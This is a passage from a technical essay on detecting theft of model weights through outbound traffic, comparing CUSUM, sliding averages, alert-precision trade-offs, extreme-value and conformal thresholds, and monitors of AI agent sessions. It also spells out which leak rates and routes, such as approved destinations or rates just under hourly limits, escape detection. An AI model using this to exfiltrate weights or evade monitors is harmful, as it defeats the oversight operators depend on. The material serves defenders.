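Both columns do reasonably well on large leaks. The left-hand CUSUM needs about four days to detect the thirty-day copy, compared with 2.7 days for the daily average. The danger is a leak below the reference level, where the total tends to fall. Tuning to the smallest leak that matters is therefore safer than tuning to the most likely one. Statisticians call a similar approach a robust test, which assumes the least favourable change from a given range. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (2026) lists robust tests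 among the main approaches to an unknown change.

But a low reference level makes the rule sensitive to ordinary growth. If legitimate traffic grows by 5% and stays there, the total in the left-hand column will raise an alarm after about 31 hours, just as it would for a 5% leak. To detect a 4% leak with a CUSUM, the operator must know the ordinary mean to within about 2%.

The operator can also run several CUSUMs at once. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, describes this method for a finite list of possible changes, with an alarm when any total reaches the threshold. Suppose the operator combines a CUSUM tuned to 1.03 MB/s with one tuned to 4 MB/s and allows each half the false alarms. The pair detects the larger leak in about 27 minutes instead of 48, and takes only about 20 minutes longer to detect the smaller leak than the 1.03 MB/s CUSUM would alone.

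The operator can also estimate the leak from recent readings. *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) describes a window-limited CUSUM that estimates the change from a sliding window of past samples, then uses that estimate and the current sample to update the running total. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) reports that, for very low false-alarm rates, this method needs a much shorter window than a likelihood-ratio test that also estimates the change from a window.

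Error in the estimate slows detection because it lowers the effective rate of information, as Lee and Xie (2026) describe in *Quickest Change-point Detection in Generalized Linear Models with Variational Estimation*. If the operator estimates the rise by averaging the last *w* independent readings, the error reduces the information per reading from *δ*² / 2 to *δ*² / 2 − 1 / (2*w*). For the leak of 1.03 MB/s, a one-hour window loses a quarter of the information, so detection takes about a third longer. A 15-minute window loses all of it, because the error in the estimate is then as large as the leak.

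Lai proposed a different window-limited CUSUM in 1998. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery*, the simple updating formula generally fails outside the basic case, so the computer has to recalculate the evidence for each possible starting time. Lai restricted the search to a sliding window of recent readings, which keeps the computation manageable. The window has to be longer than log *γ* / *I*, or it will exclude the start of the leak before enough evidence has built up. This minimum is about 7 hours for a leak of 1.03 MB/s and 52 hours for one of 0.39 MB/s.

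Windows also recover from harmless bursts on a fixed schedule, so a legitimate 9 GB transfer drops out of a sliding hourly average after an hour. With the CUSUM tuned to 1.03 MB/s, the same transfer raises the total to about 90% of its threshold. The total then falls by only 0.52 MB/s per minute on average and takes nearly five hours to return to zero. A modest busy spell during that time could set off a false alarm.

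### When an alarm counts only before a deadline

Lorden's criterion assumes that the change lasts until somebody detects it, and that a late alarm is merely worse than an early one. In a theft, an alarm that comes after all the data has left may help investigators, but it can't stop the copying. Statisticians call a change that ends by itself transient, and Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov published a 2012 article on detecting such changes.

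*Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017), a paper on satellite navigation, counts an alarm after the deadline as a miss. It aims to minimise the chance of a miss while limiting the chance of a false alarm in any period of a given length. Its proposed test, the finite moving average, sums the log-likelihood ratios of a fixed number of recent readings.

When readings follow a bell curve and a leak raises their mean, the sum used by the finite moving average rises and falls with the ordinary average over the same window. A threshold on one is therefore equivalent to a threshold on the other, whatever the size of the leak. This makes the finite moving average equivalent to the sliding average described earlier, and the operator can use it without guessing how much data a thief will take each minute.

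The operator still has to choose the window's length. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that the method seems to be sensitive to a mismatch between the window and the duration of the change. It also cites earlier work that compared the finite moving average with CUSUM for changes that were weaker than expected, short-lived or intermittent, all of which are likely in a leak.

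Tajer and Heydari compare the methods under a very short deadline, where only an alarm within two readings of the change counts. In their simulation the mean rises by one standard deviation, and the figures are for the least favourable of the starting times they tried:

| Rule | Chance of success, about 20 readings between false alarms | About 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Test designed for the two-reading deadline | 45.5% | 19.2% |
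| Single-reading threshold | 45.2% | 17.6% |
| CUSUM | 43.2% | 9.9% |

CUSUM does comparatively worse as false alarms become rarer because its total may start at zero and must reach a higher threshold within the same two readings. This doesn't contradict Moustakides's result that CUSUM minimises the worst mean delay, because this test uses a different criterion. When only the first reading after the change counts, a threshold on single readings is the best possible rule.

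With longer deadlines, the difference matters less. Tajer and Heydari prove that if the deadline exceeds log *γ* / *I* by a fixed percentage, even a simple version of their test with a constant threshold succeeds almost every time once false alarms are rare enough. A CUSUM can also be used here. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) shows that a threshold chosen to limit false alarms when monitoring for lasting changes limits them equally well for transient ones.

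A mean delay can also hide a few very slow detections. In *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) instead look for the shortest time within which a change will be detected with high probability. They use a CUSUM whose threshold rises with the logarithm of time. CUSUM does well by this standard on the leak of 1.03 MB/s. At least nine in ten such leaks would set off an alarm within about nine hours, whereas with the hourly average one in ten would go undetected for more than 100 hours.

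Some deadlines are too short for any of these rules. If the operator can accept losing at most 10 GB, a leak of 1.03 MB/s has to trigger an alarm within 2.7 hours, which is less than the 7 hours given by log *γ* / *I*. Even a window that happened to start with the leak and end at the deadline would catch it only about 30% of the time. To do better, the operator would have to accept either more than one false alarm every 3.6 years or a larger loss.

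## How do false alarms trade against data lost before detection?

One false alarm every 3.6 years is manageable for a single stream, but a company that applies the same rule to 1,000 server groups, accounts and jobs will get 277 a year, or about five a week. Somebody has to investigate each one to find out that it is false. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false alarms, but any leak will then run longer before the alarm.

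False alarms and slow detection are easier to compare if we count false alarms per year across all streams and measure slow detection by how much data is lost by the time someone stops the leak.

### The hourly rule on 1,000 streams

Suppose all 1,000 streams behave like the running example, their samples are independent, and the operator checks each stream with back-to-back hourly averages. This gives 8.76 million hourly readings a year. In one stream, a thief is copying the weights at 1.03 MB/s, a rate at which the full terabyte would take 269 hours. The mean losses are calculated with each loss capped at 1 TB.

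| Margin in standard deviations | False alarms a year | Mean wait for the alarm | Mean loss before the alarm | Chance that the whole copy leaves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11,800 | 6.3 hours | 23 GB | almost 0% |
| 3.5 | 2,000 | 15 hours | 56 GB | almost 0% |
| 4 | 277 | 44 hours | 163 GB | 0.2% |
| 4.5 | 30 | 161 hours | 490 GB | 19% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 741 hours | 840 GB | 70% |

Raising the alarm threshold from three to four standard deviations removes 98% of the false alarms but multiplies the data lost before detection by seven. At five standard deviations, false alarms almost disappear, but the mean wait for detection is nearly three times as long as the theft itself.

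The number of false alarms grows in proportion to the number of streams, but the time taken to detect a real leak depends only on the stream that contains it. With 10,000 streams, an operator who could still handle only 277 false alarms a year would need a margin of about 4.5 standard deviations and would lose about three times as much data before detecting a leak.

A CUSUM detector tuned to exactly this leak improves the trade-off at every false-alarm rate. By Siegmund's formula, about 12 GB would leak before detection at 11,800 false alarms a year, 19 GB at 277, and 27 GB at 2.5. Reducing false alarms by a factor of more than 4,000 therefore slightly more than doubles the data lost.

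If the streams had the long-range dependence of the Bellcore traffic and the operator kept the threshold of 12.07 MB/s, false alarms would increase from 277 to more than a million a year. The streams may also rise together, for example when a product launch increases traffic on all of them. This does not change the average number of false alarms, but dozens could arrive in the same hour.

### Response time

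Data keeps leaving after the alarm, so the total loss is

*L* = *r* × (*D* + *A*),

where *r* is the leak rate, *D* the detection delay and *A* the response time. The response time includes any delay in delivering the alarm, the time it waits in a queue, the investigation, and the work of stopping the transfer.

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. At 1.03 MB/s, a delay that long adds 20 GB to the loss. This nearly doubles the 23 GB lost before the alarm at a threshold of three standard deviations, but adds only about an eighth to the 163 GB lost at four. When the leak is slow and the threshold is high, most of the loss happens before the alarm.

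For a fast leak, shortening the response helps far more than improving the detection rule. At an extra 100 MB/s, a sliding hourly average raises the alarm after about 12 GB has leaked, and another 360 GB is lost every hour after that. To keep the total below 100 GB, the operator would have to stop the leak within about 15 minutes of the alarm. A better detection rule could raise the alarm a minute sooner at most.

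The two delays are also linked, because false alarms take up responders' time. At three standard deviations, the 1,000 streams produce about 32 false alarms a day. Investigating them would take 16 hours a day at half an hour each, or slightly more than 24 hours at 45 minutes each, in which case one person on duty around the clock would fall further behind every day. Real alarms would then wait longer in the queue, so lowering the threshold could increase the total loss.

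The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* treats a queue of unexamined alerts as a sign of alert fatigue, in which analysts can no longer give alerts proper attention. One of its measures is the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Detecting a problem quickly doesn't help if nobody reads the alarm, or if responders read it and dismiss it, as they did with the port-sweep alert in June 2026.

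### Why nearly every alarm is false

If the company has one real incident a year and detects it, a margin of four standard deviations gives one true alarm and 277 false ones. The precision is 1 / 278, or about 0.4%, so a responder who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99% of the time.

People tend to overestimate precision because they overlook the base rate, which is how common real incidents are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, testing 10,000 people finds the one sick person but also gives about 100 healthy people a positive result. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

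Axelsson applied the same reasoning to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an intrusion. The probability that an alarm is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(intrusion | alarm) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A* | not *I*)],

where *I* means that a record belongs to an intrusion and *A* that it sets off an alarm. If the detector flags every intrusive record and one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags only 70% of the intrusive records, the share falls only to 58%. But if it flags one harmless record in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

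From this, Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. He also believed that if precision was low, a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms, even when there was time to investigate them. He acknowledged that his probabilities were assumptions, and two intrusions a day is a high number compared with one a year.

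For half the alarms to be real in the running example, the operator could allow only one false alarm a year across all 1,000 streams. That would require a margin of about 5.2 standard deviations. At that margin, the 1.03 MB/s leak would take about 55 days on average to set off an alarm, but the thief needs only 11 days, so the hourly rule can't be both precise and fast enough for this leak.

Measured precision can be even lower than in the example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites figures from a security operations centre, a team that reviews security alerts. The team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to real attacks. In another 49%, the rule had correctly matched the activity it was written for, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. As with the new customer's traffic, better statistics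 would not have removed those alerts.

### Putting a price on both errors

One way to choose a margin is to convert both errors to money and find the lowest total. If *c* is the cost of investigating a false alarm, *F* the number of false alarms a year, *i* the number of incidents a year and *v* the damage per gigabyte lost, then

annual cost = *c* × *F* + *i* × *v* × *L*.

Raising the margin reduces false alarms (*F*) and increases the data lost before detection (*L*). The margin is best when raising it slightly would add as much expected damage from lost data as it would save in investigating false alarms.

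Suppose a false alarm costs $100 to investigate and the only incident each year is the 1.03 MB/s leak. The next table gives the annual cost for three possible values of the full terabyte, assuming damage is proportional to the share lost. It leaves out the data lost during the response, which is the same in every row unless the number of alarms slows the responders down.

| Margin in standard deviations | Weights worth $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
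|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.2 million | $1.4 million | **$3.5 million** |
| 3.5 | $0.26 million | **$0.76 million** | $5.8 million |
| 4 | **$0.19 million** | $1.7 million | $16 million |
| 4.5 | $0.49 million | $4.9 million | $49 million |
| 5 | $0.84 million | $8.4 million | $84 million |

Each tenfold increase in value lowers the best margin in the table by half a standard deviation. The best margin varies less than the number of false alarms it produces, which ranges from 277 to 11,800 a year.

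Nobody knows what the weights are worth, because the damage depends on who takes them, what that person does with them and how soon a newer model replaces them. The damage also may not be proportional to the share lost. If a partial copy were useless, the operator should care mainly about the chance that the whole terabyte leaves before an alarm. In that case, for weights worth $100 million, a margin of 3.5 would cost slightly less than one of 4 and far less than one of 3. A company that has never had an incident must also guess how many to expect each year.

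A deeper problem is that the theft of weights can't be undone, because the company can't recall them and anyone who holds one copy can make more. The formula averages over many years, which makes sense for recurring costs such as outages or unexpected cloud bills. But a company that loses its most valuable asset in the first year doesn't benefit from having chosen the margin with the lowest average cost over a century.

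The formula can still be used in reverse, to work out what a chosen margin implies about the value of the data and the frequency of incidents. Lowering the margin from four standard deviations to three adds about 11,500 false alarms a year and saves 140 GB in the incident. At $100 per alarm and one incident a year, the lower margin is worthwhile if the terabyte is worth more than about $8 million. An operator who prefers four is acting as though the terabyte were worth less or incidents were rarer.

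An operator who rejects the pricing can instead set a maximum loss and work out how many false alarms it requires. To keep the mean loss before the alarm to 50 GB, the hourly rule needs a margin of about 3.4 standard deviations, which gives about 2,500 false alarms a year, or seven a day. If the team can't investigate that many, it needs a different rule or more information about each alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that dismissing every alarm makes the detector useless.

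### A measured trade-off in DNS traffic

Published tests rarely vary the alarm threshold and report the smallest leak that each setting can detect. One exception is *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2023), which studies data theft through DNS, the system that translates internet names into network addresses. Its detector estimates how much distinct information a network sends to each domain within a two-minute window and raises an alarm if the amount exceeds a threshold.

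They set the threshold using a day of real queries from 112,000 computers, then tested the detector on another six days with simulated thefts added:

| Share of computers allowed to cause a false alarm | Smallest detectable leak |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 bytes per second |
| 0.1% | 5 bytes per second |
| 0.01% | 65 bytes per second |
| 0.001% | 275 bytes per second |

Allowing one-thousandth as many false alarms made the smallest detectable leak almost 400 times larger. If readings followed a bell curve, the same cut would require a margin less than twice as wide. Real DNS traffic evidently has far more extreme readings than a bell curve predicts, so the running example understates how much sensitivity an operator loses by reducing false alarms.

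The strictest setting still detected between 92% and 100% of the simulated thefts, depending on the tool. These rates are hard to reconcile with the stated threshold, because one of the three tools sent only one request every 1.5 seconds. A domain name has at most 255 characters, so that tool should have stayed below 170 bytes per second. The thresholds are therefore better evidence here than the detection rates.

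At 275 bytes per second, copying 1 TB would take more than a century, so DNS is a practical route for stealing passwords and card numbers but not model weights. But the cause of the false alarms is relevant to both kinds of theft. In an earlier test on eight days of traffic from 753 organisations, a threshold of 250 bytes per second left ten domains flagged. Six of them belonged to security services, some of which routinely receive file signatures through DNS. Legitimate heavy users like these stay above almost any threshold.

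Ozery and colleagues also ran the detector on 13 days of unlabelled traffic from the same number of organisations. It raised 17 alarms, and after inspecting them by hand they judged 2 to be true, a precision of 12%. One was a security company's simulated theft, and the other was a commercial service that sends private connections through DNS. The test shows that the detector can find this kind of traffic with a manageable number of alarms, but neither case was an actual theft.

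Monitoring over a longer period can detect slower leaks but delays the alarm. Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai (2017), in *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol*, argue that an hour of traffic may be too short to detect malware that sends small amounts of data, so they use a longer sliding window. With false alarms limited to one domain in 50,000, their method detected all the simulated thefts. Ozery and colleagues estimate that the slowest leak it could theoretically detect is 0.11 bytes per second, with an alarm up to six hours later. At that rate, a thief could take about 2.4 kilobytes in six hours, or roughly 60 card numbers.

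### Whether context can clear legitimate rises

Since many false alarms have a legitimate cause, an operator might clear them by looking at what the system was doing. Snowflake, a company that sells data-storage and analysis services, tested a detector that reads the sequence of actions an AI agent takes, including its requests, tool calls and results. It does not measure volume. Snowflake reviewed 610 internal sessions that the detector had flagged:

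| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Precision was 3.4% counting only confirmed cases, and would be 8% if all the unresolved cases proved real. Most false alarms came from work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. So even a detector that reads actions can have trouble telling whether someone had permission.

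Snowflake warns that these figures do not represent accuracy in production. The review covered only sessions the detector selected, so it doesn't measure how many incidents the detector missed. Without the total number of sessions, we also can't tell how much of a burden 561 false alarms are.

*Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cloud-computing benchmark of 1,252 artificial cases and reports both precision and recall on it. Each case has 450 seconds of processor, memory, disk and network readings, and an event log for the same period. A language model generated the cases, then another model and people checked them. The normal cases come from 16 scenarios in which the readings look abnormal but the log contains an innocent explanation.

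| Method | Data | Precision | Recall | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector | Readings only | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| K-means clustering | Readings only | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| Language models with a plain prompt, average | Readings and logs | 63% | 87% | 63% |
| Language-model agents with rule-based checks, average | Readings and logs | 90% | 93% | 13% |

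The readings alone were almost useless for recognizing legitimate rises as normal. K-means flagged every normal case, and its 54% precision roughly matched the share of cases that were abnormal. Models given the logs and a plain prompt still flagged 63% of the normal cases. The large improvement came from a system in which one agent examines the readings, another examines the logs, and a third combines their findings. Fixed rules then check whether the readings and logs match a known type of incident.

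Zou and colleagues did not test that system on readings alone, so their results do not show how much the logs contributed. The benchmark cases are also much shorter than a sustained leak, and more than half contain a real problem. With one incident a year, the same error rates would give much lower precision. If the system reviewed the 277 false alarms from the hourly rule and performed as it did on the benchmark, it would leave about 36 of them and keep 93% of real incidents. Precision would rise from 0.4% to about 2.5%, a large improvement, but nearly all the alarms would still be false.

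### Adding a second signal

The general method is to require two signals before interrupting anyone. Suppose that a second signal, such as an alert about unusual account permissions, is present in 80% of thefts but only 5% of false volume alarms. Both figures are invented. Requiring both signals would leave 277 × 0.05 = 14 false alarms a year and raise precision to 0.8 / (0.8 + 14), or about 5%. Recall would fall, because one theft in five never shows the second signal and so would not raise an alarm.

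Much of the combined rule's benefit comes from allowing a lower volume threshold. With a margin of 3.5 standard deviations, it gives about 100 false alarms a year and detects the theft after a mean loss of 56 GB, compared with 277 false alarms and 163 GB for a volume alarm with a margin of 4. The combined rule does better on both measures, but only for the four thefts in five that it can detect. To catch the others, which lack the second signal, the operator could also raise an alarm on volume alone at 4.5 standard deviations. The two rules together would give about 130 false alarms a year, and a theft without the second signal would still have about a 19% chance of finishing before it was detected.

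These calculations assume that the second signal is independent of whatever causes the false alarms. A new customer, for example, raises traffic and also adds a new destination address, so an alert for unfamiliar addresses would often confirm false alarms. If that alert accompanied half of the false alarms instead of 5%, 139 of them would remain and precision would be about 0.6%. Two rules based on the same meter, such as an hourly average and a CUSUM, have the same problem.

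Security operations centres provide evidence on real combinations of signals. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that scores each alert partly by what else happened around it. In their example, a crashing document reader, a newly created user or high outbound traffic may not justify a review alone, but all three on one computer within a day could mean that malware is stealing data.

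The scores combine five features: an alert's severity, the number of alerts nearby in time, the variety of those alerts, and how rare and irregular the alert's type is. The team tested the scores on eight sets of alerts, using the other seven to choose the weights for each set. The combined score ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone. Variety was the best single feature, at 87% with a one-hour window.

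For a team that can review only the top tenth of its alerts, the difference was large:

| Set of alerts | True | False | True alerts found using severity | Using the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 44 | 9,142 | about 29 | 43 |
| DEDALE Sigma | 51 | 1,768 | about 8 | 50 |

In the first set, ranking raises the precision of the reviewed alerts from about 0.5% to nearly 5%, and the team misses only one true alert. Ranking also has an advantage over strictly requiring two signals, because a low-scoring alert stays on the list and someone can still review it on a day with few alerts.

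The best version of the score uses alerts from before and after the one being scored, so it is delayed. With a one-hour window, the delay is half an hour, during which a leak at an extra 100 MB/s would lose 180 GB. A version that uses only earlier alerts gives an immediate score, but its average falls from 92% to 75%, barely better than severity alone. The choice again depends on the speed of the leak, because at 1.03 MB/s the same delay would lose less than 2 GB. Only one of the eight sets contains the normal activity of a real company, so the results on the other seven may not apply to a real network.

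Automating the search for the second signal could shorten the wait. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring in which a first detection prompts an AI agent to retrieve logs and compare events across systems. An operator could then start the search at a low volume threshold and alert a person only if it finds the second signal.

Operators often use context more crudely, by writing a permanent exception for whatever caused the last false alarm. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of security detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years. The count of added exceptions is approximate because it comes from an automatic classifier that was right about 83% of the time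 when it identified one.

Exceptions lasted just as long when they applied to the only rule in the collection that covered a type of attack. This suggests that maintainers did not prioritize reviewing the exceptions that could do the most harm. In the running example, an exception for transfers to an approved backup service would remove a regular source of false alarms, but it would also hide any theft that used the same service. The operator's alarm statistics would show only the improvement in precision.

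## How are the thresholds set?

The margins so far were mostly calculated from a bell curve with a known standard deviation. A real operator has only past records, and it can set a threshold in two ways that often give conflicting answers. It can start from the noise and find a level that ordinary traffic almost never reaches, or start from the harm and decide how much data it is willing to lose before somebody looks.

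### Reading a threshold off past records

The simplest threshold based on noise is a quantile, the value below which a given share of past readings fall. A year of records gives 8,760 hourly averages, so the 99.9% quantile is roughly the ninth highest. The readings don't have to follow a bell curve, so this method works even if very high readings are common.

Setting a threshold directly from past records fails for very rare events. The hourly threshold in the running example gives one false alarm every 3.6 years, or one in 31,600 hours. A year of records has only a 24% chance of containing a reading above that threshold. Otherwise, the threshold is above every recorded reading, and the records don't show how far above. Collecting thirty readings above it would take more than a century.

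A company with 1,000 similar streams could combine their readings after dividing each stream's deviations by that stream's standard deviation. If the scaled streams look alike, one year provides 8.76 million readings, about 277 of them above the threshold. But any stream with more extreme readings than the others will cause more than its share of false alarms.

A threshold set at a quantile is also guaranteed to flag the intended share of records only in the sample used to compute it. *DANTE* (2026), which searches for unusual signals in data from the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of 150,000 segments that contain nothing unusual. It warns that this fixes the share of flagged segments in that sample but does not establish the false-alarm rate on new data.

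### Extrapolating to rarer events

Extreme value theory uses moderately high readings to estimate how often much higher ones will occur. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) traces it to the North Sea flood of 1953, after which scientists had to work out how high Dutch dikes should be.

For most distributions, the amounts by which readings exceed a high level *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This curve has a scale *s* and a shape *ξ*. A negative shape means that readings have a maximum, zero means that the tail thins out exponentially, and a positive shape means that very high readings are relatively common. If a share *p*ᵤ of past readings exceed *u*, the threshold that a share *p* will exceed is

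*h* = *u* + (*s* / *ξ*) × [(*p*ᵤ / *p*)^*ξ* − 1].

When *ξ* is zero, this becomes *h* = *u* + *s* × log(*p*ᵤ / *p*).

Siffer and colleagues set *u* at the 98% quantile. In the running example, that is 11.06 MB/s, and about 175 hours a year exceed it, by 0.19 MB/s on average. The target *p* is one in 31,600. With the average excess held at 0.19 MB/s, the threshold depends on the shape:

| Estimated shape | Threshold (MB/s) | Margin (MB/s) |
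|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 12.05 | 2.05 |
| 0 | 12.28 | 2.28 |
| 0.1 | 12.61 | 2.61 |
| 0.2 | 13.06 | 3.06 |

The correct threshold for the bell curve is 12.07 MB/s, and a shape of −0.1 gives almost that value from one year of records. But with 175 excesses, the estimated shape has a standard error of about 0.07, so an operator could easily get 0 instead, and occasionally 0.1. With a threshold of 12.61 MB/s, a leak of 2.07 MB/s would take about seven hours to detect on average instead of two.

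The method assumes that readings are independent and that their distribution stays the same over time. In real traffic, hours of high use come in runs, so 175 excesses might represent only 40 busy spells. Keeping just the highest hour of each spell makes the excesses closer to independent but leaves fewer of them to fit.

On simulated bell-curve data, Siffer and colleagues found that the error in the threshold was small and shrank as readings accumulated. Newer evidence is mixed. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) compares the intended false-alarm rate with the rate achieved on new data from seven public datasets:

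| Datasets | Achieved when the target was 1% | Achieved when the target was 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Five with 3 to 16 measurements per item | 0.96% to 1.14% | 0.01% to 0.16% |
| Satellite, with 36 | 1.8% | 0.38% |
| Optdigits, with 64 | 4.1% | 1.2% |

The five simpler datasets are more relevant here because a usage meter gives only one measurement at a time. But an operator would need the method for false-alarm rates too rare to appear in the available records, and the study did not test rates that rare. Its lowest target was one in 1,000, about thirty times more frequent than one in 31,600.

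*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the curve only when there are at least 30 excesses. With the starting level at the 98% quantile, that takes 1,500 readings, or about nine weeks of hourly averages. This is a reasonable minimum, although the study's target was a comparatively frequent 1%.

### Controlling false alarms without a bell curve

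Conformal methods rank a new reading against past ones instead of fitting a curve. They assume the readings are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. A new hourly average then has a 1 in 8,761 chance of being higher than all 8,760 from the past year. An operator who alerts only when this happens will get about one false alarm a year, whatever the distribution.

The same argument limits how low the false-alarm rate can be set. With *n* past readings, a conformal rule cannot give a useful threshold for a false-alarm rate below 1/(*n* + 1), so a target of one false alarm in 3.6 years requires 3.6 years of records.

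*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to forecasting errors. Time series often violate exchangeability because neighbouring readings depend on each other, so the method gives more weight to past errors that resemble current conditions. The guarantee then loosens as the present differs more from the weighted past, and an operator usually doesn't know how large that difference is.

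Giving older readings less weight lets a conformal rule adapt faster to new conditions, but it also raises the lowest false-alarm rate the rule can guarantee. Suppose the operator halves the weight of past readings for every 30 days of age. All the past hourly readings together then carry as much weight as about 1,040 new ones, so the rule cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below one every 43 days.

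In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) guarantee a minimum average run length without assuming that readings are independent or follow a bell curve. The operator only has to define a class of normal behaviour. In their basketball example, they assume that no game has a points difference above 80 and that the team loses by at least one point on average. The detector flagged the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season.

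A simple version for outbound traffic works like a series of imaginary bets. Suppose that in normal conditions the expected next reading, given everything so far, is never above *m*. Each minute, the monitor stakes a new dollar on traffic being higher than *m* and leaves all earlier bets running. A reading *X* multiplies every bet by

1 + *λ*(*X* − *m*),

where *λ* sets the size of the stake and lies between 0 and 1 / *m*, so no bet can fall below zero. In normal traffic, no bet grows on average, so the expected total after *t* minutes is at most *t* dollars. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches *A* dollars, the average wait for a false alarm must therefore be at least *A* minutes.

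Detection speed depends on *m*. A first-order calculation for the 1.03 MB/s leak, with the best choice of *λ* and false alarms at least 3.6 years apart on average, gives a delay of about 8 hours if *m* is 10 MB/s. This is close to the 7 hours from the similar formula for CUSUM. If the operator sets *m* at 10.5 MB/s to allow for ordinary drift, the delay grows to about 28 hours.

Autocorrelation is a bigger problem because *m* has to cover busy spells. If the expected next reading during a busy spell is 14 MB/s, *m* must be at least that high, and the detector would miss an extra 4 MB/s in ordinary conditions. E-detectors don't require independent readings, but they still require an accurate limit on normal use.

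An average run length also allows some early false alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves for a related detector that the chance of a false alarm within *k* readings is at most *k* / *A*. With hourly readings and *A* set at 31,600, this limit is 28% for the first year. To reduce the limit to 1%, the operator would need to raise *A* to 876,000, which would slow detection.

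### Starting from the harm

Noise-based thresholds are set without considering how much damage a leak would do. The earlier allowance of 100 GB in 30 days was based on that damage, but its hourly limit of 2 GB, a margin of 0.56 MB/s, was too tight for the group's ordinary traffic.

The operator can reduce the noise by metering approved destinations separately instead of raising the allowance. Most of the group's traffic probably goes to known places, such as a content-delivery network or a backup store. The operator can use flow logs to subtract this traffic and apply the allowance to the rest.

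Suppose that the remaining traffic varies a tenth as much, so its one-minute standard deviation is 0.4 MB/s. If samples are independent, the margin of 0.56 MB/s is now over ten standard deviations of the hourly average. The next table applies Google's other limits to the same allowance, and also shows the margins if the traffic has the long-range dependence of the Bellcore records (*H* = 0.8):

| Limit on unexplained data | Margin (MB/s) | In standard deviations, independent samples | With *H* = 0.8 |
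|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB in 1 hour | 0.56 | 10.8 | 3.1 |
| 5 GB in 6 hours | 0.23 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 GB in 24 hours | 0.12 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 GB in 3 days | 0.039 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

With independent samples, all four limits are practical. With long-range dependence, the hourly limit would give about seven false alarms a year, but the three-day limit would be of little use because ordinary traffic would exceed it about 30% of the time. The operator needs the longer windows because a leak just below 0.56 MB/s could total 1.4 TB in 30 days without reaching the hourly limit. If the longer windows are too noisy, the operator has to divide the traffic further or accept either a larger loss or more false alarms.

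Even when metered separately, the approved traffic still has almost all of the original noise, so its hourly margin has to stay near 2.07 MB/s. A thief who could use an approved destination would face only this weaker limit. The operator should therefore approve specific accounts and storage locations that it controls, rather than a cloud provider's whole address range, which would include any storage that a thief rents there.

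### Baselines by hour and weekday

Part of what looks like noise may be a daily or weekly cycle. Suppose outbound traffic in the running example averages 10 MB/s but ranges from 6 MB/s at night to 14 MB/s in the afternoon. With a margin of 2.07 MB/s, a single threshold would have to be about 16 MB/s to allow for afternoon traffic. At night, an extra 10 MB/s, or 36 GB an hour, could then leave without reaching the threshold. A separate night-time baseline would lower the threshold at night to about 8 MB/s.

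*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) shows the same problem in a repeating signal. A single threshold of 2.5 misses an anomaly in a low part of the cycle because the reading is unusual for that moment but not high overall.

A baseline for each hour of the week needs 168 averages. Eight weeks of records give only eight readings for each, so the baselines are uncertain. If the operator sets the margin at four standard deviations and ignores this uncertainty, false alarms will be about two and a half times as frequent as intended. Eight readings are also far too few to estimate a rare quantile for each hour. It is better to subtract each hour's mean, combine the deviations from all 168 hours and set one margin from those, provided that busy and quiet hours vary by similar amounts.

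### What language-model traffic looks like

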